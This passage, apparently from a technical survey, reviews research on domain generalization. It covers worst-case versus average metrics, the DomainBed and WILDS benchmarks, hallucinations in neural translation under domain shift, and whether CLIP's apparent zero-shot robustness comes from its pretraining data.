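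The average drop can also stay nearly the same when the worst drop changes a lot. When Calderon and colleagues froze a smaller model's word embeddings while fine-tuning it for sentiment analysis, its average drop shrank by only half a point, but its worst target drop fell from 19.2 to 13.0.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) has a case in which the average and the worst score point in opposite directions. Its text classifiers learned from data in which a cue about the actor went together with the label. The test had three conditions:

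| Test condition | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Equal-weight average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

A developer would choose ERM if reporting the average and IRM if reporting the worst condition. If every text contained the cue, ERM would be more accurate than IRM whenever the cue agreed with the label more than about 40% of the time. The average is therefore a reasonable guide only for someone who knows roughly how often the cue will agree with the label.

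The worst score has a different weakness because it depends on how many domains the developers test. Adding a domain can lower it but never raise it, so a model tested on 50 hospitals will usually look worse than the same model tested on five. A low quantile, such as the accuracy that 90% of domains exceed, does not steadily fall as developers add domains. Eastwood and colleagues favor this kind of summary, but it needs many domains, because with only four scores the tenth percentile is the lowest score or a blend of the lowest two.

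Suppose the test domains are random draws from a large population and the developers measure each score exactly. The chance that at least one of $m$ domains is in the worst tenth of the population is $1 - 0.9^m$. The last column below gives a 90% range for the share of the population on which the model does at least as badly as on the worst domain tested.

| Domains tested | Chance of including one from the worst tenth | Share of the population at least as bad as the worst tested |
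|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 1% to 53% |
| 6 | 47% | 1% to 39% |
| 22 | 90% | 0.2% to 13% |
| 48 | 99% | 0.1% to 6% |

With six hospitals, the developers would more likely than not have missed the worst tenth of hospitals. A score as low as the worst of their six might occur at one hospital in a hundred or at more than a third of them, and the developers could not tell which from the six scores. Eastwood and colleagues' 48 test cameras would include about five from the worst tenth of cameras.

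Even the average is imprecise with only four domains. ERM's average on PACS has an uncertainty of 0.8 points, but its four scores have a standard deviation of about 9. If the four styles were a random sample of styles, the standard error of the average would be about 4.6 points. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method is tested on the same four styles.

Nobody drew these styles at random, though, so they can't be used to estimate the tenth percentile of a population. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that large pretrained models may have seen them already. Each column in the PACS table also comes from a different trained model, because the training styles change with the test style, so the worst score is not the worst case of any single model. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation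 Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommends testing each trained model on several new domains. A vendor would also need to do this before telling hospital D how badly the model might perform there.

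## Experiments that hold a domain out of training

Developers who have no data from hospital D can simulate an unseen hospital by holding out one of the hospitals they do have. They train on A and B, test on C, and then repeat the experiment with A and with B held out. By 2020, researchers had used tests like this to support dozens of published training methods for unseen domains. But they had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell how much of each result came from the method itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions.

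### How DomainBed compares methods

The first version of DomainBed has seven image datasets:

| Dataset | What the model must recognize | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | low or high digits | 3 rates at which color agrees with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | digits | 6 angles of rotation |
| PACS | objects and animals | 4 styles of picture |
| VLCS | objects | 4 collections of photographs |
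| Office-Home | household and office objects | 4 styles of picture |
| Terra Incognita | wild animals | 4 camera locations |
| DomainNet | objects | 6 styles of picture |

For each training method and dataset, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hide one domain, and set aside 20% of the data in every other domain for validation.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and train a network with each.
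3. Choose one of the 20 networks and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Repeat with each of the other domains hidden, and average the accuracies.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits.

The last step matters because a method can score best through a lucky search, and error bars that come only from retraining the chosen network don't reflect that luck.

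Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods. Three were ordinary training (ERM), group DRO and invariant risk minimization (IRM). Four others train the network to produce features with similar distributions in every training domain. One of these, CORAL, matches the features' means and covariances. The remaining two were Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and a form of meta-learning.

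The study trained 45,900 networks. Its seven datasets have 31 domains to hold out, and running nine methods with 20 settings each and three repetitions for every held-out domain requires 16,740 networks. Most of the rest were presumably trained for one of the procedures for choosing among the 20 settings.

### Choosing a network without the hidden domain

Step 3 is hard because the developers must choose a network for a domain they have no data from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and they compare three rules.

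The simplest way to choose a network is to take the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. This works if the hidden domain resembles them. In cross-validation, researchers hold out a second domain as well. If sketches are the test domain in PACS, they train three networks with each hyperparameter setting, leaving out art, cartoons or photographs in turn, and average the networks' scores, each measured on the style that network didn't see. They then use the best setting to train a final network on all three styles.

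The third rule uses labeled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these scores but do not accept them as a valid benchmark, because a developer with labeled scans from hospital D could train on those scans. They limit the advantage by allowing one check per setting, 20 in all, and by scoring only the network at the end of training. Without such limits, a researcher could check the test domain after every few steps and stop when the score happened to be highest.

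Average accuracies over the seven datasets depended more on the selection rule than on the method:

| Method | Validation on training domains | Cross-validation | Selection on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD (another feature-matching method) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

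Much of the variation between columns comes from Colored MNIST. With selection on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% there and ERM 58.5%. With validation on the training domains, both scored about 52%. When color predicts the label with 90% and 80% accuracy in the training domains, networks that follow color score higher on validation images from those domains, so selecting on them tends to discard networks that learned to ignore color. Cross-validation is no better, because the dataset has only three domains and holding out two leaves one for training, which gives IRM nothing to compare. ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 34.2% with cross-validation, which explains about 2.5 points of its 3.2-point average drop.

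IRM's small lead in the last column depends on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. Colored MNIST was designed to show IRM's strengths, and IRM gained on it only when the researchers had access to the correct answers.

### Ordinary training does as well as the special methods

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect this is due to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They do not claim to have refuted the earlier work, because some older methods might also improve with the same changes.

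Data augmentation can be described as a way of removing features. A network that sees each photograph with randomly altered colors can't rely much on exact color. If color is what changes between domains, augmentation gives some of the protection that an invariance method is meant to give, but developers have to guess correctly what will change.

Eastwood and colleagues later tabulated results for the five datasets that remain without the two versions of MNIST, choosing networks by validation on the training domains:

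| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |
| Quantile risk minimization | 77.8 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 64.1 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM on all five datasets, though DomainNet accounts for most of the difference between their averages. On the other four, ERM averages 68.9%, IRM 68.5% and group DRO 67.6%. Group DRO protects against mixtures of the training domains, but a new style of picture may not be such a mixture. CORAL did better than ERM on all five datasets. Its lead of 1.3 points is larger than the 0.3 points in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for the same datasets, so CORAL may have a real but small advantage.

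These datasets also don't closely resemble the problem of hospital D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons, when collecting a few labeled cartoons would be easier. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### WILDS and its natural shifts

WILDS, the benchmark that Koh and colleagues built from practical applications, includes that test. Its ten datasets include tissue slides from different hospitals, photographs from different wildlife cameras, and reviews by different customers. The first column of scores in the table shows ERM's performance without the shift, and the other columns show performance under it. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between rows.

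| Data | What the test adds | ERM without the shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumors in tissue | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Images of treated cells | new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | new structural families | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
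| Wheat in fields | new countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites | new countries | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | new reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
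| Code completion | new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Koh and colleagues measured the gaps in three ways. For cells, wheat, land use and wealth, the first score comes from a model that had some of the test domains in its training data, so the gap is close to a target drop. For wildlife, tumors and code, the first score comes from new data in the training domains, so the gap is a source drop. For comments and reviews, the first score is the average, and the gap shows how much worse the model does for its worst-served groups or users. The group DRO result for wheat used a slightly different test set, on which ERM scored 51.2.

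These gaps also don't show how often a new domain hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues only included datasets with a large drop. They examined several others where the shift did little harm, including restaurant reviews by new users and driving scenes in new places.

Group DRO clearly helped on only one dataset, the toxic comments, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. That is also the only dataset whose test set adds no new domain, since every demographic group was in the training data, though some were rare. CORAL and IRM also did better there, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their own code, which sampled the minority more often for those methods.

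On the other nine datasets, the only special method to beat ERM was CORAL, which scored 1.8 points higher on wildlife photographs. At the new hospital, ERM scored 70.3% and group DRO 68.4%, but the standard deviations between training runs were about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Both scores are far below the 93.2% that ERM reached at the hospitals it was trained on. These figures are early baselines, and Koh and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for later methods.

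WILDS also has a better way to choose models than DomainBed did, because it reserves some domains for validation, such as a set of cameras that appear in neither training nor testing. This uses up a small share of the training domains when there are hundreds of cameras, but it would use up a third of them if there were only three hospitals.

### Whether averages conceal the benefits

Eastwood and colleagues reply to DomainBed that the special methods may have had benefits all along that average accuracy didn't show, and they recommend looking at the domains where a model does worst. If they are right, group DRO should look better by that standard, since it trains for the worst training domain, but on the wildlife cameras it did worse than ERM. Its loss on the worst new camera was 5.54, compared with 5.25 for ERM, and its average loss was 1.73, compared with 1.31.

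The paper's own method, quantile risk minimization, did better at the tail, but on the cameras it also lowered the average loss, to 0.98 with $\alpha = 0.9$, so an ordinary comparison of averages would have found that improvement. The molecules from WILDS support the argument better, because the version with $\alpha = 0.99$ had a slightly higher average loss than ERM (0.053 against 0.051) but a lower loss on the worst test domain (7.16 against 16.04).

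Even so, that worst domain is one of 43,793, which average 3.6 molecules each, so the maximum loss could come from a handful of molecules. At the 90th percentile, the losses were 0.11 and 0.13. The published table doesn't show how group DRO and IRM compare on the molecules, because their quantiles are identical to the camera results. These quantiles also contradict the averages in the same rows, since IRM is listed with an average loss of 0.073 but a loss of at least 0.52 on three quarters of the domains.

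### Better tuning, larger networks and weight averaging

Another objection to DomainBed is that it tested old methods on small networks and searched only briefly for good settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a benchmark from May 2026, is relevant to all three objections. It compares ERM with eight specialized methods on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. It tries each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, then chooses among them using only the training domains. The study trained 7,402 networks.

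The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ERM, for the best specialized method, and for a network trained on the target domain. The two action tasks use video and sound.

| Task | What changes between domains | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | the kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | who performs the action | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
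| Faults in motors | the operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment of speakers | language and culture | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

According to the benchmark paper, specialized methods offer only marginal gains and none is best on every task. MBCD, for example, ranked first on the kitchen data and last on the motor data. This summary is a little severe, because three methods, including MOOSA, beat ERM on all four tasks, and a gain of 8 points on motor faults is not small.

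The benchmark also describes MOOSA's 2-point lead on the second task as comparable to the variation between training runs. But MOOSA and another method, SimMMDG, took the top two places in all three runs, while ERM came sixth, fifth and seventh of nine. Chance alone would rarely produce that pattern, so the lead is probably real, though small. However, the three runs share one choice of hyperparameters, so unlike DomainBed's repetitions, they cannot show whether MOOSA's lead came from a lucky hyperparameter search.

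Longer tuning might still change the ranking. A short search probably handicaps specialized methods more than ERM, because they usually have extra settings, such as the weight of a penalty, and ten random trials explore their options less thoroughly than ERM's. The benchmark's defense that a short search handicaps every method equally therefore seems doubtful, and the specialized methods may be somewhat better than their scores indicate.

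Replacing the video and sound networks with transformers raised ERM's score from 68.9% to 74.7% on humans, animals and cartoons, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.0% in kitchens. The gain on the first task was larger than the effect of changing the method. With transformers, MOOSA lost its advantage and scored about a point below ERM on both tasks. A developer who picks a method from published results would therefore need to test it again with the network the product will use.

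Large pretrained models had even more uneven results. CLIP scored 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons without training on any of the benchmark's domains, close to the 92.8% of networks trained on the target, although its pretraining data may well have included similar cartoons. In kitchens, CLIP scored 33.0%. The best pretrained model there, the smaller of two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 39.7%, which is 20 points below ERM.

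Weight averaging takes less computation. It averages the parameters from several points in training, rather than keeping only the final ones, in the hope that the average depends less on peculiarities of the training data. The MBCD paper reports that networks for sound and video learn at different speeds, which limits how well ordinary averaging works when a model combines them. MBCD therefore uses a moving average of the model as a teacher for the model in training. Its results do not isolate the effect of averaging, because MBCD also drops signals at random and adjusts the gradients.

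### More training domains

The largest gains in the 2026 benchmark came from adding domains to the training data. The figures below are again for ERM:

| Task | One training domain | All available training domains | Gain from more domains | Gain from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 51.3 | 59.8 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons | 61.5 | 68.9 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
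| Faults in motors | 42.6 | 69.9 | 27.3 | 8.3 |

The benchmark's advice to practitioners is to look for one additional diverse source of data before a better algorithm. The comparison is somewhat biased toward this advice, because adding a domain also adds training examples. A fair test of diversity would keep the total number of examples fixed. The motor experiment also added two domains rather than one. Still, a developer deciding whether to persuade another hospital to share its scans would get both more diversity and more examples, and may not care which one helps.

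Training on more domains did not help with every kind of example. Models recognized the action "drinking" in 43% to 58% of clips of humans, depending on the method, but in only 9% to 16% of clips of animals and 3% to 25% of clips of cartoon characters. No specialized method consistently fixed this, and most of their gains in overall accuracy came from actions that were already easier to recognize.

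### Fluent translations of the wrong sentence

A classifier that fails on a new domain gives a wrong label. A model that writes text can fail in a more misleading way. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical text alone and tested it on four other domains. For comparison, they trained an older kind of system, which translates phrase by phrase using statistics, and a neural system that had all five domains in its training data. The scores are BLEU:

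| Test domain | Words absent from the medical training data | Statistical, medical only | Neural, medical only | Neural, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.4% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4% | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Information technology | 20.1% | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Film subtitles | 18.2% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 18.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |

The last column helps separate a domain's difficulty from its unfamiliarity. Legal text is no harder to translate than medical text for a system trained on both, so the loss of 37 points on law comes from the missing domain. Subtitles and the Koran are hard even for a system trained on them, which accounts for part of their low scores. Unknown words explain only some of the failure, since information technology has the highest share of them but scores much better than the Koran.

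On the four new domains, the statistical and neural systems had nearly the same average scores, 11.8 and 11.7, but the neural system produced more hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning of the original. One of the paper's authors judged a random sample of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. On medical text, 2% of the neural translations were hallucinations. On the new domains, 35% were, compared with 4% for the statistical system. The neural system once turned a short German sentence advising someone to be subtle into a statement about how drugs behave in patients with kidney problems.

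Müller and colleagues attribute this to how the two systems work. The statistical system has to account for every part of the German sentence, so an unfamiliar sentence comes out garbled. The neural system predicts likely English words given a representation of the German. If that representation is unlike any in training, it can have almost no effect on the output, and the system can produce a typical medical sentence instead. A reader who knows no German can tell that a garbled translation is wrong, but not that a fluent one is. BLEU does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

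The most direct remedy they tried was reconstruction, which trains the system to recover the German sentence from its own translation and so penalizes it for dropping content. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29%, a difference that could still be due to chance if each figure is based on 400 sentences. Average BLEU on new domains rose from 11.7 to 12.5, and to 13.0 when the system also re-ranked its candidate translations by how well they predicted the original. Including those domains in training gave 35.4.

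The same two steps, reconstruction and re-ranking, helped more with Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. A system trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly legal text and press releases, scored 52.5 on text of that kind and 18.9 on blog posts. Using both steps raised the blog score to 21.6. A language this small may have no text from other domains to add to the training data.

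### Worst-domain training with several experts

*RoME* (Pu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies group DRO to mixed-integer linear programs rather than to images or language. Solving such a program means minimizing a linear function, such as total cost, under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. In planning which warehouses to open, for example, each warehouse has a variable that is 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays closed. Exact solvers can take very long on large programs, so a neural network first predicts the probability that each of these 0-or-1 variables is 1. The solver then considers only solutions near the prediction.

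"Near" means that the absolute differences between the solution and the predicted probabilities add up to at most a limit $\Delta$. If the network predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for three warehouses, opening the first and third has a distance of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, while opening all three has a distance of 1.2. With $\Delta = 1$, the search would include the first plan but exclude the second, even if the second were better. A bad prediction on an unfamiliar kind of problem can therefore exclude good solutions from the search.

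The domains here are families of problems, such as packing or covering problems, whose constraints have different structures. A single network may not suit them all. RoME contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much to rely on each. If $h_j$ describes variable $j$ and $f^{(m)}$ is expert $m$, the combined output is

$$z_j = \sum_m \alpha_m f^{(m)}(h_j),$$

where the gate computes the weights $\alpha_m$ from a summary of the whole problem, and the weights add up to 1. A problem from a new family can thus get a new blend of existing experts. This relaxes one limit on group DRO, which otherwise has to find a single compromise for every domain.

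RoME trains with group DRO across problem families. Within a family, it adds small random changes to the gate's input summary and penalizes the network if its output changes much. This is meant to keep the choice of experts stable when a problem does not clearly belong to any known family. Another penalty discourages the experts from all learning the same thing.

Pu and colleagues trained one model on three families of problems and report an average improvement of 67.7% over strong baselines on five families. If those five include the three used in training, the average mixes seen and unseen domains. Pu and colleagues also report gains on MIPLIB, a collection of real problems, without further training on it.

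The experiments varied the number of training families and the number of experts. Training on more varied families and using a suitable number of experts both brought the solutions closer to the best known ones. The result for families agrees with the 2026 benchmark's advice to collect more domains. The 67.7% figure is for the whole system, including its experts, gate and penalties, so it can't be credited to group DRO. Measuring group DRO's contribution would require training the same experts on the same families with ordinary averaging in place of the worst-family weights.

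## Whether the test domain was really absent from pretraining

CLIP scored 91.1% on a benchmark of humans, animals and cartoons without training on any of the benchmark's domains. Results like this make unseen domains look like a solved problem. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) attributes such models' "remarkable zero-shot generalization capability to novel objects and domains" to extensive pretraining.

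CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which turn an image and a sentence into lists of numbers of the same length. Training on images and captions from the web makes the numbers for each image similar to those for its own caption and unlike those for other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model compares them all with the picture. If $I$ is the vector for the image and $T_c$ the vector for class $c$, the probability of that class is

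$$P(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(I, T_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\cos(I, T_{c'})/\tau)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives more of the probability to the closest description. The model needs no labeled sketches to classify a sketch. Li and colleagues list a zero-shot accuracy of 62.6% on the sketches in DomainNet, which has 345 classes, and 82.9% on its photographs.

The argument that this settles the matter goes as follows:

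1. CLIP recognizes many objects in sketches without training on a sketch benchmark.
2. Sketches were absent from its training data.
3. CLIP can therefore transfer to a domain it has never seen.
4. It will probably do the same for other unseen domains.

The first premise is a measurement, but the second is doubtful. "Zero-shot" here means only that nobody trained the model on the benchmark, so it may still have seen millions of sketches elsewhere. Sketches are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that "renditions", its term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images, make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet and at least 7.9% (about 16 million images) of LAION-200M, a public web collection. OpenAI's training set for CLIP is private, so outsiders can't count the sketches in it.

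The last step is also weak. The same CLIP model scored only 13.7% on quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of simple doodles. Li and colleagues' theory for their fine-tuning method assumes that the new domain's inputs are a mixture of the training domains' inputs, so it would not cover a hospital with a new kind of scanner.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

On ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of ImageNet's test set, most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP loses only 6. But CLIP differs from those networks in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its smaller drop in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They judged each by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score by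 the trend among ImageNet networks.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | earlier studies that trained on random subsets | none |
| Captions during training | the same images with captions or with class labels | none |
| Wording of the class descriptions | over a hundred variations | none beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss | image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet | little or none |
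| Source of the images | photos from ImageNet or from a broader Flickr collection | large |

For the second test, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. The comparison is less decisive for sketches than for other shifts, because the caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet but only 2.7% on sketches, too low to show much of a difference.

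Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on 14.8 million Flickr images without using the text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, so most of that robustness must come from the images.

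This leaves two explanations. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the collection might contain drawings. Only the first would be transfer to an unseen domain, and the experiments above cannot distinguish them.

### Training sets without drawings

Deleting training images that closely resemble the test images does not necessarily remove the test domain. Deleting near-copies of a test sketch of a dog, for example, leaves all the other drawings in place, including different sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and others deleted such similar images in an early study, and CLIP still did well on sketches. But a later study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

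They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labeled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the texture was fine-grained or flat and simplified. They trained classifiers on most of these labels to sort the rest of LAION-200M, and kept only images that were classified with high confidence. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, and found that in several of them at least 5% of the images were from the wrong domain.

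They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images each. The table gives the average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training set | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

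Training without renditions gave less than half the accuracy on renditions that training on the random sample did, but slightly higher accuracy on natural images. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have helped. But training on either of the two mixed sets, which contained only natural images and renditions, worked just as well.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains, which slightly overstates the case. With hundreds of classes, 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing, so something learned from photographs carried over, unless renditions that the filter missed explain the result. The filter for natural images had a precision of 98% on validation images and 95% on test images, so between one and three million of the 57 million images may not have been natural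 photographs, although many of those were probably ambiguous rather than drawings.

Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. This suggests that a large collection of scans from elsewhere might reduce the number hospital D has to supply, though not to zero.

The largest of these training sets was still much smaller than the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP. Removing renditions reduced accuracy by about the same relative amount for every training set from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the same at larger scales and for other domains. The measured trend supports the expectation about scale, but they have not tested other domains.

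### Other styles as a partial substitute

A network that has seen paintings and clip art but no sketches is in a different position from one that has seen only photographs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these cases. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, keeping the training sets of comparable size, and always tested on the same set of classes. For sketches the results were:

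| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

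Adding the four other styles closes a little over two fifths of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. This is better evidence of transfer to an unseen domain than CLIP's usual scores, because the experimenters controlled which styles they added. The 19.5% may be slightly too high, because some of the photographs came from a part of DomainNet that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found to contain images from the wrong domain.

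The two studies define domains differently, which reconciles their results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat paintings, clip art and sketches as one domain and remove all of it. The model that scored 30.1% had seen the test domain by their definition, but not by that of Kempf and colleagues. The improvement seems to come from similar styles in the training data. Some styles raised accuracy on the test domain much more than others, and a few lowered it slightly. Even the diverse mixtures failed on quickdraw. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the networks' internal features for quickdraw, which had little in common with those for the other styles.

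More surprisingly, training on sketches of some DomainNet classes did not help the model recognize sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points when they used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, which supports that explanation. Similarly, if hospital D sent the developers scans from pneumonia patients only, a model trained on them might treat the look of D's scanner as a sign of pneumonia.

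Ordinary classifiers trained on these mixtures became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently more robust than they were. This qualifies the earlier finding about captions, because the images may not fully explain CLIP's robustness. However, Fang and colleagues saw no such difference when they trained both kinds of model on ImageNet photographs.

### Rare concepts

A style can be common in the training data while a particular object is rare in it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied objects and other concepts rather than styles. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept's name and an automatic tagger found the concept in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance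 of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. In a made-up case where every tenfold increase adds 10 points, the pattern looks like this:

| Training images of the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |

The trend might have arisen because test images of common concepts are more likely to have near-copies in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues therefore examined a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic image–text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

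Neither check rules out the possibility that rare concepts are inherently harder to recognize. The researchers' "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. But telling a wormsnake from other small snakes would probably be difficult even with plenty of training photographs, so some of that gap would remain if the concepts were common. The gap also narrowed among larger models as ImageNet accuracy rose, with each additional point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 more on the rare concepts.

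The title's claim about "zero-shot" also goes beyond the trend. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a line fitted to concepts with positive counts gives no definite prediction for a concept with none. The study therefore mainly covers the equivalent of minority domains. However, concept frequencies were correlated across four of the datasets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so concepts that are rare in one tend to be rare in the others. This is a reason to doubt that another web crawl would fill the gaps.

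If styles follow a similar curve, imperfect filtering matters a great deal. In the made-up case, a filter that removed 99% of a million images would leave 10,000, and the model would still score 50%. Someone who believed the filter had removed everything would mistake that score for transfer to an unseen domain.

### Unlearning in place of retraining

Retraining a large model without a domain takes a lot of compute, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries two tests that need less. The first fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and measures how accuracy changes on 33 other datasets. Each dataset's distance from ImageNet is the average of an image score and a text score. For the image score, a network estimates how unfamiliar a picture is. For the text score, CLIP assigns probabilities across the combined class names of ImageNet and the other dataset, and the score is the total probability of the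 names specific to that dataset.

The more distant a dataset was, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.756. On the most distant datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than the original CLIP. But the correlation was only −0.099 for the image score alone and −0.608 for the text score, so unfamiliar class names predicted the losses much better than unfamiliar-looking images did. The distances are also measured from ImageNet, so a distant dataset can still resemble millions of images in CLIP's pretraining data. The test shows that fine-tuning on photographs can weaken CLIP's existing abilities, but it doesn't identify a domain absent from CLIP's pretraining data.

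The second test tries to create one by unlearning, which means training a model further to make it forget. The experimenters attached a small classifier to CLIP's image network and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise. At the same time, they trained the image network to defeat that classifier by making the two indistinguishable. They also continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images so that CLIP would keep its general abilities. Some of the resulting accuracies were:

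| Test | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
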